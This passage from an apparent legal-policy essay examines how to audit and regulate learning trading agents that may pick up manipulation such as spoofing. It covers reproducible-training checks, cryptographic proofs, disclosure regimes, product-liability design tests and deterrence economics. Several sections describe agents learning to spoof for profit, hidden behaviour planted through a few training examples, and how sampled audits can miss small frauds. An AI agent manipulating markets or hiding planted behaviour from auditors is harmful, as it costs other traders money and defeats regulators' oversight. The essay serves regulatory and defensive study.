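Analysts can ask narrower questions about an ordinary neural network. For example, they could train a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal values when it places an order, whether it will cancel that order within a second. If the classifier succeeds, the network already held information about the cancellation when it placed the order. This would interest a prosecutor, but it wouldn't show that the agent placed the order to mislead anyone, since an honest market maker's network might give the same result. If the classifier fails, it may have been too simple to detect the information. With current methods, analysts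 can sometimes find a bad rule in a network, but they can't prove that it contains none.

### Could a supervisor rerun the training?

A supervisor could check a firm's training records by repeating the training and comparing the results, but a mismatch would not be evidence of cheating. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid networks.

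Starting from the same weights with the same random numbers doesn't fully solve this, because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parallel parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*. In reinforcement learning, a difference in the last digit can change one trading order, and then every later price in the simulator.

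Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, fixing the order of every sum so that an auditor can reproduce any training step exactly on ordinary hardware. Repeating the whole run on one machine was not feasible, so they propose that many auditors each check a few steps. Making training checkable can add only modestly to its running time. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 steps that it tested on larger models, and making the training repeatable added roughly 9–13%. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a short fingerprint of the model at each update and repeat only a random sample of updates, which added at most 19%.

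Sampling catches large frauds better than small ones. If an inspector repeats a random 1% of the updates, the chance of missing all *k* false ones is 0.99^*k*, which is about 90% for 10 false updates and under 1% for 500. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

When the inspector can see the training data, Liu and Sharma's method can also confirm that the firm did not use a particular item. A regulator could then check that a firm had not trained its agent on the official test scenarios, although the method would probably miss a slightly altered copy.

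All three projects used language models that learn from text. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data by trading in a simulator, so an auditor would also have to reproduce the simulated market. But many trading networks are far smaller than these models. With a small network, an auditor could feasibly repeat the whole training from several new random starts and count how many of the agents misbehave. The count can be informative because results can vary between runs. Tran and Yu's fine-tuning, for example, made undercutting unprofitable in only four of nine runs.

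### Are cryptographic proofs practical?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm convince an inspector that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In principle, a firm could prove its whole training run this way and keep its data and weights secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, think this would take too much computation to be practical for large language models. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older image-recognition network. At that rate, a million steps would take more than 28 years.

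Under one proposal, the firm instead proves facts about the finished model. It first commits to the model's weights, using a code that it cannot later match to different weights. The auditor then chooses the inputs, and the firm proves what the model computes from them. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and checking a proof took under half a second. The proof covers a copy of the model with rounded weights, which might choose a different action from the original when two actions score almost the same.

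A supervisor could use this approach to test an agent without holding a copy. The firm would answer every query, and the supervisor would then pick 1,000 answers at random for the firm to prove. At 50 seconds each, that would take about 14 hours. If the firm had faked 1% of its answers, the sample would have about a 0.004% chance of including none of them. A firm whose agent isn't a language model would need new proof software.

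Chips that certify which program they are running are faster, but *OVIG* (2026) cautions that their guarantees hold only if the hardware is properly isolated and does not leak information.

Even a complete proof of training would show only that the firm followed its declared procedure, not that the agent would avoid manipulation, since Byrd could have supplied such a proof for the agent that spoofed.

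### The dispute over Regulation AT

The CFTC has already tried and failed to get access to trading firms' code without a subpoena. Its December 2015 proposal, Regulation Automated Trading (Reg AT), would have required firms to keep a "source code repository", with a record of who changed the code, when and why, and to make it available for inspection under ordinary record-keeping rules.

Firms regarded their code as their most valuable property. According to WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016), many argued that code held on government servers would be vulnerable to cyberattack. Others said that regulators wouldn't understand the code, or that code alone couldn't explain a trading incident. The campaign group Better Markets supported the demand for code, arguing that without it regulators faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone".

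In November 2016, the CFTC made concessions in its revised text, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). Its staff would have needed a subpoena or a "special call" to get access, and the commissioners would have had to approve either one. In response to the complaint about context, the revision would also have required firms to keep their systems' activity logs. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade body, still described access without a subpoena as the most contentious part.

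In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, Giancarlo (2016) pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena. A special call would be no faster, since it also needed a vote. The only difference he saw was that owners would lose the chance to challenge the demand. He listed recent data breaches at other federal agencies and added that the CFTC's own servers had crashed in an attack hours after it announced the vote. He also feared that foreign governments would copy the rule, and that firms would be liable for handing over suppliers' code they did not control.

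In June 2020 the commission voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal. The notice, CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), specifically rejected making firms produce source code without a subpoena. The risk principles that replaced the proposal gave the agency no new access to code.

This outcome suits a design duty badly, because the CFTC typically issues subpoenas in enforcement investigations, and someone has to check a design before launch, when there is nothing yet to investigate. A later commission could propose new powers, but it shouldn't simply revive Reg AT. The revised definition of source code included "parameters used to carry out the trading", which would probably cover a network's weights but less clearly the reward and the simulated market, which a firm uses before trading starts. The objection that code explains little by itself is also stronger for an agent whose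 strategy is stored in its weights.

The fear of code theft is easier to address than it was in 2016. Giancarlo himself suggested that officials could read code at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection. With query access, they don't need to take the code.

### Describing and registering algorithms

Other regulators ask firms to describe their algorithms. In the EU, a firm must notify its supervisor that it trades by algorithm, and the supervisor can then ask for a description of its strategies. ESMA expects firms to state in their annual self-assessment, article by article, whether they comply with the detailed rules. It also expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Researchers can't reliably do this for neural networks, so supervisors will probably have to accept a general account for those algorithms.

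ESMA found that firms disagree about what counts as one strategy. Some might treat many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others might claim to have thousands. ESMA's briefing defines a strategy partly by its trading objective, so a firm whose market-making agent had learned to spoof could in good faith describe the strategy as "market making".

China requires more information in advance. Under a rule that took effect on 8 October 2024, investors must report before they begin program trading, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator issues 'comprehensive, systematic regulation' on quantitative trading* (2024). The legal publisher Conventus Law says the report includes the strategy's main content, the highest rates at which the program places and cancels orders, and the software's name, version and developer. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's criteria, foreign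 investors who trade Shanghai shares through Hong Kong must report if they use software they developed themselves, so this would cover a firm that trained its own agent. In the futures market, brokers must refuse to open new positions for clients who won't file a missing report, according to a notice carried by Mondo Visione.

The declared order rates are the most useful part because an exchange can compare them with live orders. The strategy description is limited, as in Europe, because the firm can report only what it knows. Updates are also slow for a learning agent. Investors using the Hong Kong route have five trading days to report a material change, according to Simmons & Simmons' *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading*, and a firm that retrains every night could replace its agent several times in that period.

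Shanghai's rules single out high-frequency traders, which they define as accounts with more than 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day (Global Times, *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading*, 2025). The spoofer in the example order book sends 14 messages per cycle. It could complete 1,428 cycles a day and earn $21,420 without reaching the daily threshold.

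A register is still worth having because it gives a supervisor a list of agents to test and a named firm to question. But registering an agent is not evidence that it trades lawfully.

### Who should do the checking?

In 2016, several firms told the CFTC that it lacked the resources to understand their code. That objection is weaker now that a supervisor can use a language model to read a large codebase and point an engineer to the reward and the order limits. No comparable tool exists for a network's weights. Supervisors are already buying or building AI tools, but for other purposes. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies use them to monitor exposures and communications. This monitoring is closer to analysing live records than to inspecting an agent's policy.

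Outside auditors could supply the skills that supervisors lack. Specialists who inspect agents at several firms would learn what normal training records look like, and few supervisors could match their pay. But a firm might choose an auditor who asks easy questions. *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets* (Fletcher and Le, 2022) cautions against relying on self-regulation, and letting a firm select and pay its own auditor is close to self-regulation.

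Reg AT's revised text included a weaker form of outside checking. Firms that bought their trading software could rely on the supplier's certificate for some duties, provided they investigated whether the certificate was accurate. The agency's staff had raised the idea at a public meeting in June 2016, before the revision, and two companies objected that trading firms might not have the expertise to investigate.

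The UK has a better model, in which the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review by a "skilled person", appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. For a trading agent, the supervisor could choose the test scenarios and the training steps to repeat, and leave the technical work to the auditor. It would need only a small expert staff to understand and challenge the results. The supervisor could also test the auditors by occasionally sending them an agent it has trained to manipulate the market and checking whether they detect the manipulation.

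## Treating a manipulative agent as a defective design

An inspector who finds that an agent learned to spoof still has to decide whether the firm should have built it differently. US courts have long decided such questions about cars and machine tools under product liability, the law on harm from defective products. In their main test for a defective design, courts assess the product rather than the maker's state of mind, so the test could in principle cover spoofing that nobody planned.

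### Three tests for a bad design

Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. About half the states have dropped or restricted this test, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024).

The consumer expectations test suits a trading agent badly. The agent's only consumer is the firm that runs it, which may be content with the profits from manipulation. If a court asked instead what other traders expect, they would expect not to be spoofed, so every episode would prove a defect however carefully the firm had designed the agent. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, argue that consumer expectations cannot work as a stand-alone test except where a product malfunctions. That exception would cover an agent that sends the same order 10,000 times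 because of a software fault, but not one that spoofs because spoofing is profitable and its training rewarded profit.

Henderson and Twerski drafted the newer test for the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements. Section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats a design as defective if "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Consumer expectations become one factor among many, according to FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*. A claimant against a trading firm would have to name a specific change, such as a cap on the total quantity the agent can display, and show that the firm should have made it.

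Ordinary negligence asks whether the firm took reasonable care. In a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Negligence involves much the same weighing of risk against utility as section 2(b), and the article *Restatement Third, Torts* notes that many courts trace that weighing to negligence law. The two tests can still give different results. Suppose a firm spent months testing its agent, missed the spoofing, and could have prevented it with a cheap order cap. A jury might find that the firm was careful but the design was defective. If the firm had run no tests, a claimant could show carelessness without describing a better agent, but would still have to prove that testing would have caught the spoofing.

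### Two million dollars against five

Suppose an agent spoofs 12 times a year and each episode costs other traders $500,000, for an expected annual harm of $6 million. The table compares three possible changes.

| Change to the agent | Lawful profit lost per year | Harm avoided per year | Reasonable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit on message rate | $2 million | $1 million | No |
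| Manipulation penalty in training, plus a cap on total quantity | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| No waiting orders | $8 million | $6 million | No |

The claimant needs only one change that passes, so the second row is enough to make the original design defective.

The cost column counts only lawful profit. Suppose the original agent earns $12 million a year, $3 million of it from spoofing that the second change would prevent, and the restrained agent earns $7 million. The firm could say that restraint costs it $5 million, equal to the harm avoided. A court that excluded the spoofing profit would put the cost at $2 million. But somebody has to separate the lawful profit from the unlawful, since the firm's accounts won't list them separately.

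The comparison should also include costs to other people. If the restrained agent quoted so cautiously that its customers paid another $4 million a year, the total cost would be $6 million and the alternative would fail.

The harm estimate is probably the weakest number. The second change prevents 10 of the 12 episodes, so it passes only if each episode costs other traders more than $200,000. If the firm's economist persuaded the jury that prices would have moved anyway and that the figure was $150,000, the agent would no longer count as defective.

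### What a claimant would have to show

According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, expert testimony that the maker could reasonably have adopted the alternative design at the time of sale is enough, even if that design is not on the market.

Published examples of restrained agents would help with part of this. Byrd's guided agents, which made about a third of the unguided agents' profit in simulation, show that the technique existed by 2022, but not what it would have cost a particular firm in a real market.

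More convincing evidence would come from the firm's own agent. An expert could retrain it with the proposed restraint, run both versions on the same simulated days, and compare their profits and other traders' losses. The claimant needs the reward code, the simulator and the training logs to do this. A US court can order a firm to hand these over, but usually only after the claim has survived a motion to dismiss. Until then, the claimant may have little more than public order data that does not name the traders.

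The best alternative design might be in the firm's own training logs. Suppose they show that the firm trained a version with a heavier penalty, saw that it cancelled fewer large orders and earned less, and deployed a different version. The logs would then show that the rejected version was feasible. Later improvements are less useful to a claimant, because federal rules of evidence generally bar using a fix made after the harm to prove that the original design was defective. A duty to keep a record of every training run would therefore help private claimants as well as inspectors.

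The Restatement's commentary suggests that a claimant might not have to show an alternative design if a product is so dangerous and so nearly useless that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use it. A program that can only spoof has no lawful use, but a court might not accept that losing money counts as "extreme danger".

### Two programs that people designed

Regulators have already brought cases that depended on how a trading program worked. In the first, SEC (2014) fined Athena Capital Research, a New York high-frequency trading firm, $1 million for manipulating the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq stocks with an algorithm it called Gravy.

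Athena traded on imbalances in Nasdaq's closing auction. If buyers wanted 100,000 more shares than sellers were offering, it would enter an order to sell 100,000 in the auction and buy those shares in ordinary trading before the auction took place. Its Gravy algorithm left much of this buying to the last two seconds. The purchases raised the market price, Nasdaq used that price to set the auction price, and Athena sold at the higher price. From June to December 2009, Athena's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close.

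The case for intent rested heavily on emails. According to the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law, one manager wrote, "make sure we always do our Gravy with enough size." The next day Gravy's "accumulation", apparently the share of the trading it handled, rose from 25% to 60%. When Nasdaq sent an automated alert about possible manipulation, the chief technology officer forwarded it and warned against doing anything to "kill the golden goose". *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (Carberry, Little and Pell, 2014) says the SEC cited many such emails to show that Athena meant to move prices. Athena settled without admitting or denying the findings.

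Gravy could have failed a design test even without the emails. Nasdaq begins announcing imbalances ten minutes before the close, so an obvious alternative was to spread the buying over those ten minutes. Athena had one lawful reason to wait. If its auction order went unfilled, it would be stuck overnight with shares it didn't want. But it had built algorithms called Collars, which eventually got its auction orders at least partly filled more than 98% of the time, so it had much less reason to buy so late. A learning agent could arrive at the same timing through training, and the same comparison with an alternative design would work.

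The other case concerned a supplier, Jitesh Thakkar's company Edge Financial Technologies, which wrote custom software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it to spoof stock-index futures. The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020) describes the software's "Back-of-Book" function. If a trader increased an order's size, the exchange sent it to the back of the queue at that price. When enough other orders had joined behind Sarao's, the function cut his order by one contract and then raised it by one, which put it last again. If any part of the order traded anyway, the function cancelled the rest at once.

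During the trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because there was too little evidence that he had an agreement with Sarao, and the jury split 10–2 in his favour on the spoofing counts, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). The government then dropped the case. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing programmer mistrial sparks questions about future DOJ prosecutions* reports that Thakkar had earned $24,000 from software that Sarao used to make more than $13 million, and that Thakkar's lawyer compared him to someone who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal.

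The CFTC did better against the company. Edge agreed to pay $72,600 for aiding and abetting. CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) calls the matter a case of first impression. Edge too settled without admitting the findings, and the agency dropped its claims against Thakkar himself (Rosen (2020), *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). According to the order, Edge knew what the function was for, and its written specification recorded that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders.

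A claimant under section 2(b) could do without that document by comparing the software with a version that lacked the function. Cancelling the rest of a partly filled order can be lawful, so that feature alone would be weak evidence. But few honest traders want a large visible order that avoids being filled, and removing the combination would have barely affected lawful users. The court's remedy resembled a product recall, since it banned Edge from selling or keeping any software that contained the function.

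### Is an agent that never leaves the firm a product?

The Restatement covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, which it defines mainly as tangible things. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims go ahead against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app. Unlike Edge, which sold its software, a firm that trains an agent and runs it on its own computers distributes nothing, so an injured trader would probably have to sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product.

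EU law is clearer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product however the maker supplies it, and counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. It also covers products that a business puts into service without selling them. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses, Januschewsky (2026) says that using software only internally does not make a firm a manufacturer. That seems right for a firm that uses someone else's program, but hard to reconcile with the directive's text for a firm that builds its own.

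The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. Germany has passed its national law, while Austria had not yet put a government bill before its parliament as of early December, Januschewsky reports. An older agent could still be covered, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even when the modification results from continuous learning.

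### Losing only money

A spoofer's victims lose only money, which defeats most product claims. Under the US economic loss rule, a claimant generally cannot recover a purely financial loss in product liability or negligence unless it follows from an injury or damage to property, and manipulating a share's price does not damage the share itself.

The rule is especially strict towards strangers. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The court worried that it could find no sensible limit on liability, since a disaster costs almost everyone nearby money. A false price similarly affects everyone who trades on it. Courts make exceptions where the parties have a special relationship, but traders on an anonymous exchange don't know who they are trading with.

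The EU directive excludes these claims on two grounds. Only natural persons can claim, so a market-making firm or a pension fund cannot. Private investors can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data, but not for purely economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive also gives customers no claim against the company that sold them an AI agent if the agent loses their money. It adds that JPMorgan warned in October that clients who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. National law may still allow other claims.

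A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would remove much of the obstacle. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, mainly in response to chatbots that had harmed children. As introduced, it would treat AI systems as products, use a design test close to section 2(b), and count financial injury as harm. It would apply mainly to developers, and to deployers in narrower cases, such as when they substantially change a system. A trading firm that trained its own agent would be a developer in the ordinary sense. But the sponsors were not thinking of traders on the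 other side of an exchange, and a court might still hesitate to let all of them sue.

Traders can already sue over manipulation under US securities and futures law, without claiming that a product was defective. JPMorgan agreed in 2021 to pay $60 million to settle such claims over its staff's spoofing in precious-metals futures. But those laws generally require intent, and a private claimant must describe in detail the purpose of the scheme and each defendant's part in it. When a learning agent manipulates a market, there may be no such intent.

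### Who lost what?

Even without the economic loss rule, a claimant has to prove a loss. In the example order book, the false sell orders led a nervous holder to sell 900 shares at 99.99. If she would have sold anyway, she would have got 100.00 for the first 300 and 99.99 for the rest, so the spoofer cost her $3. If she would have kept her shares, she gave up shares worth about 100.005 each, a loss of $13.50. Only she knows which is true, and she may not be sure. An honest buyer bought 400 of her 900 shares.

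A class action can pool thousands of such losses, but the facts would differ for each member. The claimants would also have to show that the alternative design would have avoided the harm. A restrained agent would have traded differently all day, so the market at the moment of each loss would have been different too. Experts can only simulate that market, and simulators give different predictions of how prices respond to cancelled orders.

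The EU directive eases this kind of difficulty. A claimant who makes a plausible case can get relevant evidence from the manufacturer, and a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds it. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without explaining how the AI system works internally. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

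### What the firm could have known

Under section 2(b), the safer design must have been available when the maker sold the product. The EU directive has a separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the firm itself knew. Member states can remove this defence for some kinds of product.

The defence now looks weak for ordinary spoofing, because Martínez-Miranda and colleagues described the problem in 2015 and Byrd published a partial remedy in 2022. A firm can't excuse itself by saying it hadn't read the literature. The defence would be much stronger for a form of manipulation that nobody had described, which is where a learning agent most needs supervision.

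A firm might also argue that its agent was sound at launch and learned to spoof later. The directive largely rules out this defence while the software remains under the manufacturer's control. Its preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Nightly retraining would therefore be no excuse if the directive covered the traders' losses, but it does not cover them.

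### A standard for supervisors

The design test is more useful to a regulator than to an injured trader. A regulator doesn't need to show that the agent is a product, find the seller who lost $3, or get around the economic loss rule. It can also apply the test before launch and see designs from many firms. If one market maker already runs a restrained agent at modest cost, a competitor that claims restraint is impossible is probably wrong, and the regulator can challenge the claim without revealing whose agent it was.

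The supervisor could require each firm to train at least two restrained versions of its agent and run them beside the original in the same simulated market. The firm would report the lawful profit lost and the harm avoided, and explain why it had rejected any version that passed the test. An inspector could rerun the comparison. The rule could borrow from the EU directive and presume the design defective if the firm had skipped the comparison or lost the records of it.

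Firms would have an incentive to choose weak alternative designs and exaggerate their cost, so the supervisor should be able to name an alternative itself. Engineers could also reach very different estimates of harm unless the regulator specified the simulated market and the formula. Even then, the result would be only a rough guide to whether a restraint is worth having.

Section 2(b) needs one change for this purpose, a stricter cost test. It would let a firm leave $1 million of harm unprevented because preventing it costs $2 million, though the ban on spoofing makes no such allowance. British workplace safety law is stricter and generally requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a regulator set that limit at three times the harm avoided, the firm would have to adopt the message-rate limit in the first row of the table, taken by itself. It would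 not have to give up waiting orders, because doing so would cost $6 million more than the second design and prevent only $1 million more harm.

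## Rules on process or liability for results

A supervisor who requires firms to compare designs before launch is imposing a process mandate, a rule that prescribes the steps a firm must take, whatever the outcome. The law could instead impose outcome liability, which leaves the design to the firm and holds it responsible for any manipulation that occurs, regardless of the steps it took.

### The case for judging results

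A deployer knows far more about its agent than any official does. It can see which training runs went wrong and quickly test fixes. If it must pay for the harm its agent causes, it has a reason to use that knowledge and to take precautions that no rule-writer has thought of. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists differences in knowledge among four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable. Another is administrative cost, which often favours liability because the authorities need to act only when harm occurs. The other two are the chance that a firm can't pay for the harm and the chance that nobody sues it.

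Detailed duties also become outdated quickly. A rule written in 2022 about reward functions would have covered little of what a language-model trader does, but liability for manipulation applies whatever technology a firm uses.

Liability can also affect how many agents a firm runs. Suppose an agent meets every design rule, but each year it earns the firm $60,000 and causes other traders $100,000 of harm on average. The firm would keep running the agent under a process mandate, but would switch it off if it had to pay for the harm.

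A negligent firm can also treat process rules as a box-ticking exercise, running the required tests and filing the report while ignoring what its staff suspect. If the agent later manipulates the market, the firm will argue that it did everything the regulator asked, and a court may well sympathise.

### Why the largest possible fine may be too small

The case for liability assumes that firms expect to be caught and can pay. A firm that weighs only the money will be deterred if

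penalty > gain from manipulating / chance of detection

If manipulation would earn a firm $10 million and the authorities catch it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter the firm. A firm with $30 million in capital can't pay that. The most it could lose is its capital plus the gain, or $40 million, which is an expected loss of $4 million. Manipulation would still earn it $6 million on average. To deter this firm, the authorities would have to catch manipulation more than one time in four.

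The one-in-ten figure may be optimistic for some abuses. Rauterberg (2025) points out in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that a benchmark manipulator trades at a loss, so the traders on the other side gain and have little reason to report it. The investors who lose may never have traded in that market.

Even after misconduct is detected, prosecutors usually have to prove intent. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) lists this among the key challenges for regulators. If prosecutors won only half of the detected cases, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $200 million.

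In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the American law professor Yesha Yadav argued that none of the usual liability standards fits algorithmic trading well. An intent standard doesn't cover harm that nobody planned. Under a negligence standard, a court has to decide how well a careful firm could have predicted its algorithm's behaviour alongside many other algorithms. Strict liability, which ignores fault, punishes firms for errors they could not have prevented, and the losses can spread through linked markets until they are too large for any firm to pay. Gina-Gail Fletcher, also an American law professor, stressed in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that deterrence requires certainty of punishment, which a law based on intent can't provide when the trader is an algorithm.

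These objections are strongest against large penalties imposed after the event. They are weaker against a strict duty to repay profits, because a firm that has made $10 million by manipulation can usually afford to give it back.

### Azzutti's plan for credible deterrence

Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, applies the same economic theory to the European Union. He favours raising the chance of punishment over raising the fine, citing research that suggests offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size. Vague definitions of manipulation and differences in enforcement between countries lower that likelihood in the EU. Germany, for example, has no corporate criminal liability.

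Azzutti's first remedy is to define manipulation by its harm to the market. Under one version he discusses, trading is manipulative if it puts pressure on a price without adequate information to justify it. This removes the need to prove intent, but it could catch a pension fund that sells shares to pay pensions. He accepts that regulators would first have to define adequate information, and that this is difficult.

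He would also make firms criminally liable for recklessness and shift the burden of proof to them. Once a supervisor identified a suspicious pattern, the firm would have to show with documents that it took proper precautions and had a legitimate reason for the trades. A firm that could not explain its agent's conduct would count as reckless. Since researchers can't reliably explain why a neural network acts as it does, a court applying this test could convict almost any firm whose network produced a suspicious pattern. It would be fairer to let the firm answer with evidence of how it designed and tested the agent. Even then, a reversed burden is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence in criminal cases, so it is better suited to civil penalties.

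Azzutti proposes strict liability for civil penalties, with a single EU-wide route for regulators and victims to bring claims. Firms might insure themselves if insurers could estimate the risk, or they might pay into a compensation fund. Insurance would do more to help victims than to deter misconduct. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to insure against its fines.

Azzutti also considers deterring the agent itself by building the likelihood and size of punishment into its objective. He doubts that this is practical while the legal definitions are so vague. Even if it were practical, an agent that correctly weighed the expected penalty of $4 million against the gain of $10 million in the example above would manipulate the market. The penalty in an agent's reward should therefore depend on what the agent does, not on the odds of getting caught.

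### What a process mandate changes

Inspectors can detect missing tests much more easily than they can detect manipulation. Suppose the required tests cost $1 million a year, and inspectors visit one firm in five each year and always notice missing tests. A penalty above $5 million would then deter a firm from skipping the tests to save money, and a firm with $30 million in capital could pay it.

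If the firm already suspects that its agent earns $10 million by manipulation and that a test would expose it, skipping the test is worth $11 million. The penalty would then have to exceed $55 million, which the firm can't pay either. An exchange can solve this problem by refusing orders from any agent without a valid test, since the firm then can't trade unless it has the agent tested or fakes a test.

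Process mandates are therefore most useful against firms that would manipulate markets by accident. Learning agents make such accidents more likely. Outcome liability does the least to prevent them, because a firm can't weigh a penalty for conduct it doesn't know about and can only decide how hard to look for it.

### Firms that write their own plans

A mandate can let different firms take different steps. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods, such as a cap on orders. Performance-based rules set a required result, such as a maximum manipulation score. Management-based rules require each firm to study its own risks and write a plan to control them, and officials can hold the firm to standards for that planning.

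Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for the third approach is strongest when firms differ widely or change quickly, and when the government can't easily measure the result it wants. Trading agents meet both conditions, because a bank's execution algorithm and a market maker's neural network need different controls, and a manipulation score is only an estimate.

US food regulation gives the clearest model. Since the 1990s, meat processors have had to write Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points plans. The table shows how each step might carry over to trading.

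| Step in a food plant | Possible equivalent for a trading agent |
|---|---|
| List the hazards at every stage of production | List the ways the agent could profit from manipulation or collusion |
| Find the critical points where the plant can control them | Choose control points, such as the order gateway and the release of each retrained version |
| Set a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature | Set a cap on the total quantity displayed and a maximum manipulation score |
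| Correct any breach and keep affected food off the market | Withdraw the agent, find the cause and retest |
| Keep records that inspectors can read | Keep training runs, rejected orders and test results |

The regulator must still decide how tightly to bind firms to their plans. Meat processors don't need advance approval for their plans, but they break the rules if the plan is inadequate or they ship contaminated food. Chemical plants must audit their compliance every three years. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they don't have to carry it out.

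The evidence on how well process rules work is mixed. In a 2007 study of 14 states that had adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals, the economist Lori Bennear found that the rules cut factories' releases by nearly 30%, but the effect lasted only about six years. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main means of environmental protection. Planning rules for hazardous chemicals also covered BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Federal safety officials had inspected the site after earlier accidents but had not recognised the risk of a disaster.

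Trading is probably a harder case than pollution or food safety. A factory that studies its use of chemicals may find ways to save money, and a food company loses customers if it makes them ill. But a trading firm that studies its agent honestly may discover that it has to give up a profitable strategy. So the regulator needs a check that doesn't depend on the firm's plan. Meat inspectors can take their own samples, and a trading supervisor could similarly run the agent in its own simulated market.

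### What control failures have cost firms

Regulators already punish trading firms for poor controls. In late July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, a large US broker, failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. On 1 August, old code on that server sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. In October 2013 the SEC charged Knight in its first case under the market access rule.

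| Firm and year of penalty | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, US, 2013 | Released software without adequate controls to stop faulty orders | $12 million |
| Citigroup, UK, 2024 | Had weak controls when a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares and entered $444 billion | £61.6 million |
| Citigroup, Germany, 2024 | Lacked adequate limits on its algorithmic trading | About €13 million |
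| JPMorgan, US, 2024 | Left trading on at least 30 venues out of its surveillance | $348 million to banking regulators |

The authorities did not have to prove in any of these cases that anyone intended to manipulate a market. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the mistaken order, but its algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The UK regulators could fine the bank for the weak controls without deciding who had lost money.

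Knight also shows that a firm can have inadequate controls even when it has a strong financial reason to be careful. Its own loss was 38 times the SEC's penalty. If the risk of a ruinous loss didn't produce adequate controls, the more distant risk of a fine for manipulation may not either.

Three of the four penalties followed accidents that the whole market could see. The JPMorgan case is closer to the enforcement a design duty would need, because the missing surveillance was itself the violation. But JPMorgan said it had found the gap on its own, and a supervisor who waits for firms to report such gaps will miss the firms that don't look for them.

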